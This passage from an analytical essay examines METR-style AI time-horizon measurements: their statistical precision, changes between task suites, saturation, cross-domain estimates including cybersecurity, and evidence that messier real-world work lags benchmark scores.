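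However, the count of 14 understates the evidence for a two-hour horizon, because tasks outside that range also help to determine it. With a logistic curve, the information a task gives about the 50% point is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing the task. This value is 0.25 at the horizon, 0.16 where the model passes 80% or 20% of tasks, and 0.02 where it passes 98%. With a β of 0.86, success falls from 80% to 20% between 24 minutes and ten hours, which covers about 40 tasks at nine tasks per doubling.

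If each task counts as one independent pass or failure, 40 tasks determine a model's horizon to within a factor of about 2.2 with 95% confidence, while 14 would determine it to within a factor of 3.4. METR's intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, which is close to the result for 40 tasks. A single model's horizon is therefore imprecise, but less so than it would be with 14 tasks.

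Readers also disputed that security training explained the growth. One compared the success rates of Anthropic's models by task length and found that Claude Opus 4.5's improvement came mostly from tasks of four to 16 hours, not from the two-to-four-hour tasks where the security contests are concentrated. Another argued that the evidence for exponential growth includes six years of models and similar trends in other data sets, not just the 2025 results. Shash42's critique applies most strongly to comparisons between two recent models, because a handful of tasks can reverse their ranking. It applies less to the growth rate, unless developers' training increasingly favours the kinds of task in the suite.

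### The same period on two suites

For TH1.1, METR added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones, increasing the total from 170 to 228. The number of RE-Bench tasks fell from seven to five. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or 26% more doublings per year. Both estimates cover the same period, so the difference does not reflect faster AI progress.

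Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the trend line fitted to TH1 rises by six doublings and the one fitted to TH1.1 by seven and a half. The change of suite and testing software therefore multiplied the measured growth by almost three. Very little of this increase came from Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes on TH1 and which Cotra, writing after the switch, put at about five hours. The increase must have come mainly from lower horizons for older models, higher horizons for other recent models, or both.

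Lower scores for old models are enough to steepen a trend. If five models come out eight months apart and a new suite halves the horizons of only the first two, the trend across all five becomes steeper.

| Release | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 10 min | 5 min |
| Month 8 | 20 min | 10 min |
| Month 16 | 40 min | 40 min |
| Month 24 | 80 min | 80 min |
| Month 32 | 160 min | 160 min |

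The fitted doubling time falls from 8 months to 6.2 months. The forecast for one year after the last model rises from 7.5 to almost 12 hours, although none of the three latest models performed any better.

Such a correction could still be right, because a suite with more tasks should measure the old models more accurately. But GPT-4's four-minute horizon is in the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes, so the horizons of GPT-4 and similar models are especially sensitive to a change of tasks. These horizons are also at the start of the post-2023 trend, where they have the most influence on its slope.

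### Saturation

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. With a β of 0.86, a model's success rate falls to 20% on tasks five times as long as its horizon. TH1.1 has tasks of up to 30 hours, so it includes tasks that long only for models with horizons of up to six hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon would pass 37% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite would have no tasks long enough for it to fail reliably. This fits METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours.

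Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. On a logarithmic scale, the interval extends twice as far above the estimate as below it, because the suite has plenty of tasks that could reveal a shorter horizon and very few that could rule out a longer one. Partly for this reason, Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

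The suite had begun to saturate earlier than the May 2026 warning suggests. On TH1, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes, an 11-fold range. On the larger TH1.1, the range for Opus 4.6 was 12-fold, so expanding the suite kept pace with roughly one new model. METR (2026) explained in its progress report for that winter that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

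METR lacks a suite that separates the best models, so it has had to rely on narrower evidence. In November 2026, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which the AI tries to speed up the training of a small language model. One task can be enough to detect a large improvement, but METR cannot use it to determine how far the improvement extends to other work or to estimate a time horizon.

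### TH2 and its headline result

METR's third suite, TH2, has tasks of up to 200 hours, or five working weeks. It also includes more open-ended work, and METR's November update looked separately at tasks that depend on judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites *The Information* in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. A working week is longer than any task in TH1.1.

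Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Over a year, a doubling time of 2.1 months would give about 52-fold growth, and one of 4.9 months about 5.5-fold.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | From 40 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 52 times | 4.3 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 7.4 months |
| 4.9 months | 5.5 times | 10.1 months |

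The interval contains TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months), so the fall from 4.3 months to 3.6 is not good evidence that progress sped up during 2026. The interval does exclude the seven months that METR reported in March 2025 and METR's TH1 estimate of 165 days (5.4 months) for models since 2023. Taken at face value, recent growth is faster than the trend since 2019, but it is unclear whether growth is still accelerating.

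Kinniment and colleagues report robustness checks and diagnostics with their time-horizon estimate. For a new suite, the most informative checks are those that could reveal a difference between its old and new tasks. For example, METR can compare the slope with and without the added tasks, or remove those whose human times are estimates. Refitting the usual logistic curve on different subsets is less useful for detecting a change in how difficulty varies with length, because every refit assumes a straight-line relation. Nguyen and Fithian point out that such refits would miss a bend among tasks longer than a day.

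Their alternative is to plot each task's estimated difficulty against its human time and compare the resulting curve with a reference line. The line rises by 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time, the slope at which human time accounts for half of the variation in difficulty. If the curve were much flatter than the line for TH2's longest tasks, growth in the horizons would exaggerate the gain in ability.

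TH2 may not stay useful for long. By the standard of a 20% success rate on the longest tasks, it can measure horizons of up to 40 hours, about the level that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. METR's less strict warning for TH1.1 applied to horizons beyond about half the length of the longest task, which would put TH2's limit at 107 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would take about five months to go from 40 hours to 107.

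### Whether new tasks select for the trend

METR keeps adding tasks too long for the best models to complete reliably, and newer models then complete many of them. A sceptic could suspect that this cycle alone produces the upward trend. Shash42 made a related argument that the trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, METR's choice of which models to add, and the use of tasks that developers are trying to master. In support, shash42 recovered the exponential trend using only each model's overall success rate and the distribution of task lengths, with β fixed at 0.7.

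That result does not mean that METR's spacing of the tasks creates the exponential growth. Suppose four successive models have horizons of one, two, four and eight hours, and each passes every task up to its horizon. On a suite with one task for every whole number of hours, they pass one, two, four and eight tasks. On a suite with tasks of one, two, four, eight and 16 hours, they pass one, two, three and four. The success rates grow differently, but anyone who knows the task lengths can work out the same four horizons from either suite. The growth rate also depends on release dates, as a reader replied to shash42: a new model that solves one more task continues the trend only if it is released on time. If AI systems stopped improving, they would keep failing the new tasks and the trend line would flatten.

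If METR chose tasks because current models fail them, the measured horizons would grow too fast. For example, a current model with a true horizon of two hours would pass 20 of 40 two-hour tasks, and a successor with a true horizon of eight hours would pass those 20 and 12 others. If METR kept only the 20 tasks that the current model had failed, the successor would pass 60% of them, and the current model might pass 10% on new attempts. With a β of 1, the measured horizons would be 13 minutes and three hours. Both would be too short, but the growth between them would be 3.8 doublings instead of two. If the models came out eight months apart, the measured doubling time would be 2.1 months instead of four.

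Choosing tasks for their length avoids this problem, because the longer tasks then include easy ones as well as hard ones. METR's published criteria cover a task's field, the clarity of its instructions and automatic scoring, not whether a particular model fails it. METR would still have to avoid informally selecting tasks that models fail, for example by discarding a long task because a model solved it unexpectedly quickly.

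Models released after a suite was fixed offer a direct test, since METR could not have chosen the tasks with their results in view. On TH1, the longest horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to four hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later. This implies a doubling time of 3.9 months, which falls between the headline figures from TH1.1 and TH2. Rapid growth therefore also appeared on a suite that METR had not adjusted in the meantime. The test is weak, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 alone allows a doubling time anywhere from two to ten months.

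A suite's upper limit can also hide growth. If models improve faster than METR can build long tasks, the newest models reach the limit and METR cannot tell how far beyond it they are. If models improve more slowly, some tasks remain unsolved and METR can see the slowdown. A lag in building tasks is therefore more likely to hide a real acceleration than to create a false one.

Selection by the kind of task is more plausible. Long tasks are easiest to add to a suite when a program can score them. Newsroom America notes that developers have made their gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. METR's suites are therefore concentrated in the work where this training is most effective, so a trend measured on them may be steeper than one for work in general.

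## The same measurement outside software

If METR's suites favour work that developers can easily train models on, other subject areas might have shorter horizons, slower growth or both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, looked for such differences in nine existing benchmarks. The benchmarks covered competition mathematics (MATH and a mock version of the AIME, a US contest), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), computer use (OSWorld and WebArena), questions about videos, and Tesla's driving software. METR relied almost entirely on published scores.

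### Estimating a horizon from one overall score

Where scores were available for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted h and β as usual, and for multiple-choice questions it also allowed for correct guesses. But many leaderboards give only one percentage for the whole benchmark, which isn't enough to determine both h and β. For these, METR assumed that β equalled its average on METR's own suite, then searched for the h that would produce the published score, given the benchmark's task lengths. The average was about 0.6 per doubling of task length, or 0.87 in the natural-log units of the earlier formulas. On METR's own suite, the shortcut's horizons were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

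A wrong guess for β can distort the growth rate. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people the same time t, the true slope is β and METR assumes β₀. Both curves must match the observed score, so

β₀(log h₀ − log t) = β(log h − log t)

where h₀ is the estimated horizon and h the true one. The estimated horizon therefore grows β/β₀ times as fast on a log scale. If the true slope is twice the assumed one, a true doubling time of six months comes out as three. The effect is smaller when task lengths vary widely. METR saw it on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope was much steeper than 0.6 and the shortcut gave faster growth than the full fit.

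METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25 per doubling. When β is 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only e^0.25, or 1.28, compared with 1.82 when β is 0.6.

### Similar growth at very different levels

On science questions, mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. METR's suite was in the middle of this group. For visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap equals 5.6 doublings, or almost two years of growth at four months per doubling.

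Such a gap may come from one weak skill. OSWorld's creators found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failed attempts, so better clicking alone might have raised the horizon sharply. METR doubted that poor clicking also explained the weak results on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure. Horizons can be even shorter for physical work. METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

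Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on a one-hour task, and used distances reported by drivers. The trend covers only Tesla's product, and METR thought that Tesla's competitor Waymo was probably far ahead.

The levels are rough because METR had no timed human attempts for many of the tasks. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, tried 28 MATH problems, solved 24 and used those times for the benchmark. For LiveCodeBench, Kwa assumed eight, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on past practice for job interviews. If Kwa is faster or slower than other people by a constant factor, the doubling times are unaffected. If hard problems take much longer relative to easy ones than these times imply, true growth was faster than METR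 estimated.

### Two very fast trends and their human times

Estimates of how long tasks take can greatly affect the measured trend. Kwa and colleagues found a 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, largely because annotators' guesses were far too short for the easiest fixes.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, found a similarly fast trend using recorded human times on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve partly by programming. On 50 of these problems, the longest 50% horizon rose from about five minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 a year later, or five and a half doublings. The fitted doubling time was about 75 days. Over almost the same period, METR's longest horizon rose from 59 minutes to 12 hours, or 3.6 doublings.

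Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times as the human time for each problem. The website starts the clock when it publishes a problem, not when someone begins work, and the fastest solvers usually start soonest. They are also exceptionally quick, which helps explain why Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of only 3.4 hours on these problems.

The trend line is based on seven models, and only three or four problems took people longer than the best models' horizons. Scaffolding with a more elaborate solving loop raised GPT-5's horizon from 34 minutes to 86, an increase that would take more than three months on the fitted trend. Holmes and Schmitt left such loops out of the trend and call its doubling time a descriptive statistic, not a stable law.

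### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the most evidence from outside METR. The first estimate came from *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which applied METR's method to five benchmarks. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, while o3 had reached 110 minutes on METR's tasks. In a forum discussion, Peters (2025) agreed that the human times might account for much of this gap. Peters had based many of the estimates on times from the CyBench benchmark, which were not very comparable with other human times.

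The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research later ran a larger study with ten professional security experts. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the study used seven benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

Those figures are for models limited to two million tokens each, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, a higher limit raised the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the study's recent growth rate, an increase that large would take ten months if test conditions stayed the same.

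AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives estimates from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has its own cyber tasks.

| Estimate | Success rate | Models since | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | about 2020 | about 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | late 2024 | 4.7 months |

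AISI's estimate in November 2025 was eight months. The revision roughly doubled the implied annual growth, from just under threefold to almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model would have moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above the trend. For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons for software since late 2024.

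AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated how long the rest would take them. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit their success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. In separate tests on simulated company networks, AISI found that larger token budgets help recent models most. If the same is true of its shorter tasks, a fixed limit understates growth.

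### Areas where human time does not predict success

A horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for AI, a property Nguyen and Fithian call predictiveness. The horizon for self-driving grows slowly. In some other areas, success barely depends on task length, so there is no meaningful horizon to track over time.

In METR's cross-domain study, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are 1 minute and 45 minutes, the odds of failure rose by a factor of only about 1.15 each time video length doubled. Extrapolating the curve puts 50% accuracy beyond 1,000 minutes, a figure that mostly reflects how flat the curve is. METR suspected that longer videos do not require more reasoning steps, since the questions are usually no more complicated. To check whether irrelevant footage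 was hiding a relationship between length and accuracy, it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with labels for the relevant segments. The length of those segments made little or no difference to accuracy.

The result on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, was more surprising because those jobs resemble METR's tasks. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but o1's success rate had no significant correlation with price. In January 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa still did not know why. Timed human attempts might predict success better than video length or job price, since a person can skip through a long video and a client can overpay for an easy job. So neither result proves that human time fails as a predictor.

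Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* because they asked workers how long tasks take. They used 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and had GPT-5 write realistic examples of each. Experienced workers then judged answers from 41 models. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

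Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points from a 60% success rate. When they refitted METR's data in the same way, the log-odds fell by 1.08. At 0.27, the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.08 each time task length doubles, far below METR's minimum of 1.28, and the 50% horizon would be more than 100,000 times as long as the 80% horizon. In 11 of 22 groups of occupations, they could not distinguish the effect of task length from zero.

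Mertens and colleagues nevertheless calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, while warning that a flat curve makes this number misleadingly short. If b is the fall in log-odds for a tenfold increase in length, and δ is the monthly rise in log-odds as models improve, the doubling time is

D = b × log₁₀ 2 / δ

Their figures imply a δ of about 0.03. The table keeps that rate of improvement and changes only b.

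| Fall in log-odds per tenfold length | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1.08, as on METR's tasks | 10.8 months |
| 0.27, as on the O*NET tasks | 2.7 months |
| 0.05, invented | 0.5 months |

Success rates rise equally fast in all three rows. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report success rates, which rose by eight to ten percentage points a year. Which kind of progress is faster can also depend on the measure. When only answers better than an average worker's counted as successes, the doubling time was shorter, at 1.6 months, but the failure rate took longer to halve than under the easier standard.

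The subject area alone doesn't explain the flat curve, because the fall for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, almost the same as the overall figure. Mertens and colleagues also considered errors in the reported times, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR, and half of METR's estimates are probably within a factor of about two. Mertens and colleagues think the nature of the tasks matters more, since METR's tasks have definite right answers and theirs often don't.

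The format may also have contributed. Each prompt contained all the information needed and limited answers to 700 words, yet the computer and mathematical tasks supposedly took people 20 hours on average. If the workers reported the time for the whole job but judged a short written answer that covered only part of it, the long tasks were easier than their recorded lengths suggest. The study is strong evidence that horizons don't suit this kind of test, but weaker evidence that length hardly matters when an AI has to do the entire job.

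### What the exponential trends have in common

METR found no area in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This agreement is limited evidence, because the method turns a steady rise in log-odds into exponential growth wherever difficulty increases with the logarithm of human time. Most of the trends also track the same few language models. A general improvement in those models would show up in every benchmark, so the benchmarks don't independently confirm each other.

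The selection of models and benchmarks also biases measured trends towards growth. METR's trend lines include only models with a longer time horizon than every earlier model, so the lines cannot fall. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks for skills that models are about to acquire, as METR acknowledges.

The results count against the idea that METR's particular tasks or baseliners created the growth. AISI's estimate is the best evidence, because AISI used its own tasks and human times and still got a similar rate. But the results don't support a single rate for all work. A doubling time of two months gives 64-fold growth in a year, and one of 20 months gives 1.5-fold. METR notes that its benchmarks leave out most of the key skills in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Mertens and colleagues found no clear effect of task length for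 healthcare practitioners, a group that includes nurses, so success rates would probably measure progress on practitioners' written work better than any time horizon.

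## Messy tasks and strict scoring

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. On its measurements page, METR calls them "much cleaner" than real economically valuable labor. An employee told to "fix the slow reports" has to find out which reports are slow, how fast they need to be and who else depends on them. METR supplies this kind of information at the start of a task, and a program checks the result. Messier tasks and stricter scoring both lower the time horizon, but it is less clear whether they also change its growth rate.

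### How METR measured messiness

A task is messy to the extent that it is ill-defined, depends on context or is hard to score automatically. Messiness is separate from length and difficulty. Copying 500 paper records into a spreadsheet takes a long time, but it is neither messy nor hard. Proving a theorem can be extremely hard even though everyone agrees on what counts as a proof. Deciding how to answer an angry client may take only ten minutes, but the facts are incomplete and the answer is hard to score automatically. Messiness is also separate from the scoring method, since the same code can be scored differently by automated tests and by an experienced colleague.

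Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which take people a minute or more, on 16 messiness factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the problem is novel and whether the environment changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, and they found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

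An extra term in the success curve shows how both results can hold:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t) − cm

Here m is the task's messiness score and c is how much each point of messiness lowers the log-odds of success. The 50% horizon on tasks with messiness m is then h · e^(−cm/β). If c and β are the same for every model, a given level of messiness divides every model's horizon by the same factor and the doubling time doesn't change. If messiness reduces newer models' success less, c falls over time and horizons grow faster on messy tasks than on clean ones.

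Suppose messiness lowers a model's success rate from 50% to 30% on tasks as long as its horizon. With a β of 0.86, its horizon on the messy tasks is 37% as long as on the clean ones. The difference is 1.4 doublings, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The comparison covers a narrow range of messiness, because a program can score every task in the suite. Even the messier tasks lack much of what Kwa and colleagues consider typical of real work, such as dealing with other agents and meeting high reliability requirements. The similar trends are therefore good evidence about moderately messy tasks, but only weak evidence about jobs with no clear specification.

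Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of failed runs and noticed that agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 repeated failed actions in 12 of 31 failed runs, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. An agent that can't check its own work may be unable to tell that it has stopped too soon.

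### Passing tests and producing usable work

Automatic scoring of software usually relies on tests that check whether the code behaves correctly. Maintainers deciding whether to merge the code also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and includes its own tests. Judging a submission on all these criteria is called holistic scoring.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two methods on 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories, using AI agents from early 2025. METR spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, mainly on testing and version control, then picked one run per task at random. Reviewers judged whether the project could merge each submission without substantial extra work, and METR compared their verdicts with the results of the reference tests. The agents often wrote working code that was not usable as it stood because of poor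 test coverage, formatting errors or low code quality. With only 18 runs, a success rate near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-generated patches (proposed code changes). METR concluded that maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests. The developer news site daily.dev reports that merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores. Maintainers objected to poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of core functionality.

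Maintainers can also reject good work, so METR adjusted the results using maintainers' verdicts on human-written patches. For example, if maintainers accepted 70% of human patches and 35% of AI patches that passed the tests, the adjusted acceptance rate for AI patches would be 50% (35/70).

A 50% rejection rate can shorten a 50% horizon by far more than half. Suppose maintainers reject half of the passing patches at every task length. A model that passes the tests on every short task then gets only half of its patches merged on those tasks, and a smaller share on longer ones, so its 50% horizon shrinks to almost nothing. If maintainers reject fewer patches on short tasks, the horizon is longer by an amount that depends on how the rejection rate changes with task length, so no single factor converts a horizon based on tests into one based on merged code.

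METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on capability. A human developer would normally get comments from the maintainer and revise the patch, but the agents had only one attempt. The models also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may differ for current models.

Automatic scoring can be too strict as well. In an analysis of flawed coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that developers write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. In METR's sample, however, the errors that favoured the models were larger overall.

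METR's study also contains weaker evidence about growth. daily.dev reports that quality as judged by maintainers may be improving more slowly than benchmark scores. Part of such a difference would appear even if maintainers kept accepting the same share of passing patches. If they always reject half, a rise in test scores from 40% to 60% raises merge rates from 20% to 30%, which is half the gain in percentage points and a third less growth in log-odds.

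### Costly tasks and slow feedback in TH2

Kinniment and colleagues looked at messier work directly in METR's November 2026 update. They found lower success rates on costlier tasks but a similar doubling time, much as Kwa and colleagues had found for messier tasks.

Other tasks in the update had no quick or automatic way to check whether a model had succeeded. Newsroom America describes two, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

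Models are improving at this kind of work. METR rates evaluation designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier it rated models' designs "clearly below the bar". But two verbal grades don't give a growth rate, because nobody knows how far apart they are. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

### Naam's argument from company data

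Naam assumes that benchmarks favour clear-cut work because their designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Records of how companies use AI don't have this particular bias. Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to derive the internal 80% horizons of about 12 and nine minutes.

Naam then converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons to estimate how long the horizons should be according to benchmarks. When Naam matches the models, the benchmark-based 80% horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The ratios of 133 and 177 come from comparing with the best models available on September 1. Naam also tests *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasts very fast AI progress, and gets ratios of 111 and 114.

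Naam's last premise is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly from June to October, much more slowly than *AI 2027* would predict. Naam concludes that such charts are badly misleading about AI's current abilities and their future growth.

For a forecaster, the claim about growth matters more than the 33-fold gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is a fixed delay of about 18 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months. If growth is slower on real work, the delay would get longer every year.

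### What OpenAI's figures imply about growth

One of Naam's two company sources is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes its results for tasks researchers delegated to agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

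These four percentages allow a rough check on the growth rate. The calculation below uses the geometric mean of each range's endpoints as the typical task length (about two hours 50 minutes and five hours 40 minutes) and fits METR's logistic curve to the two points for each month. One version gives each month its own slope, β, and the other uses the average of the two slopes for both months.

| Slope of the curve | Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
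|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Separate | 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| Shared | 50% | 37 min | 2 h 30 min | 3.5 months |
| Shared | 80% | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

Slow growth like Naam's appears only in the 80% horizon, and only when the March and October curves have separate slopes. In log-odds, success rose slightly more on the longer tasks, so October's curve is flatter than March's. A flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length, which cancels most of the improvement. The result is also very sensitive to small errors. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the doubling time of the 80% horizon would have been about six months instead of 19.

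None of the four success rates is near 80%, so the 80% horizons in the table are extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of several minutes. Results on short delegated tasks would be a much better test. The 50% horizons need less extrapolation, and their doubling times of 3.5 and 5 months are close to METR's recent estimates. OpenAI's figures therefore don't show that growth on real work is generally slower. They are compatible with Naam's narrower claim that reliability has barely improved, but don't establish it.

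The gap in level is also smaller at 50%. Faisal reports about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which is 16 to 18 times the October horizons in the table. That ratio is about half of Naam's for OpenAI at 80%. This comparison is approximate because researchers may have used several models during the month.

### What researchers choose to delegate

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the rise in success could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

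Agents' success rates depend heavily on the kind of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of trained models). If researchers first delegated only inference coding and then switched 43% of their requests to training-run checks, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 48% with no change in the agents. OpenAI measured a rise of the same size, 23 points, on tasks of two to four hours. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove the effect of the task mix, because a three-hour check and a three-hour coding job can differ greatly in difficulty.

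Researchers may also delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would make the measured rise too small. In a September report also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI wrote that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. The change in the mix of tasks could therefore have inflated the measured rise or hidden part of the real one, and the published success rates alone can't show which effect was larger.

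OpenAI's standard of success is also strict because it counts only tasks that agents finish without anyone stepping in. An agent that needs one short correction during a four-hour job counts as a failure, even though it may have saved its user most of that time. In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It defined the intern as working under human direction. Both reports can be right, because doing some multi-day tasks with direction is much easier than reliably doing, without help, whatever researchers delegate.

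The gap also depends on whose working time the company counts. The 12 minutes may be the time for someone who already knows the code. If so, adding the roughly 80 extra minutes that contractors needed on METR's repository tasks raises it to 92 minutes and reduces the gap from 33-fold to about fourfold. The 80-minute figure comes from only four tasks, far too few for a reliable correction, but the calculation shows that different ways of counting human time could account for much of the gap.

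### Three objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure. Converting the index into time horizons requires models that have both an index score and a measured horizon, and METR considers its TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Naam's 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models already exceeds that limit. Since 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as 80% horizons, that figure implies a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, which no published METR measurement supports.

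Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI's own models is more plausible than the ratio of 133. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours, which implies a 50% horizon of 26 to 40 hours. The upper end matches Faisal's figure for GPT-6 Astra.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why the ratio rises from 33 to 133 when Naam uses the best models from any company, but not the 33-fold gap for OpenAI's own models. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data and criticizes the company for publishing too little. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on ratings by Claude. The reported share doesn't include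 success rates by task length, so it can't be converted into a time horizon.

The last objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. Researchers may ask for a bug fix when the fault lies in someone else's system, or for an improvement that doesn't exist. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.86, this cuts the 80% horizon by more than half and the 50% horizon by less than a quarter. If two tasks in ten are impossible, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80%. METR removes broken tasks from its suite when it finds them, so the objection weakens any direct comparison between its 80% horizons and those for delegated tasks. This matters less to a company that wants to know how often delegation works, because its staff do make impossible requests.

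### Whether messier work improves more slowly

The evidence for a large difference in level is strong. Models do worse on messier tasks of the same length, maintainers reject many patches that pass tests, and agents complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. The size of the difference depends on the success threshold, the standard of success and the choice of human times, so a factor of 33 is one estimate among many.

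The evidence on growth is mixed. Developers' reliance on reinforcement learning is a good reason to expect faster progress on clean tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, but it warns that the speed-up may not extend beyond programming and mathematics, where these metrics are concentrated and correctness is easy to verify. The merge rates and Naam's 80% horizons also suggest slower growth on real work. However, the trends are similar for METR's messier and costlier tasks, and the 50% horizon rises rapidly in OpenAI's figures.

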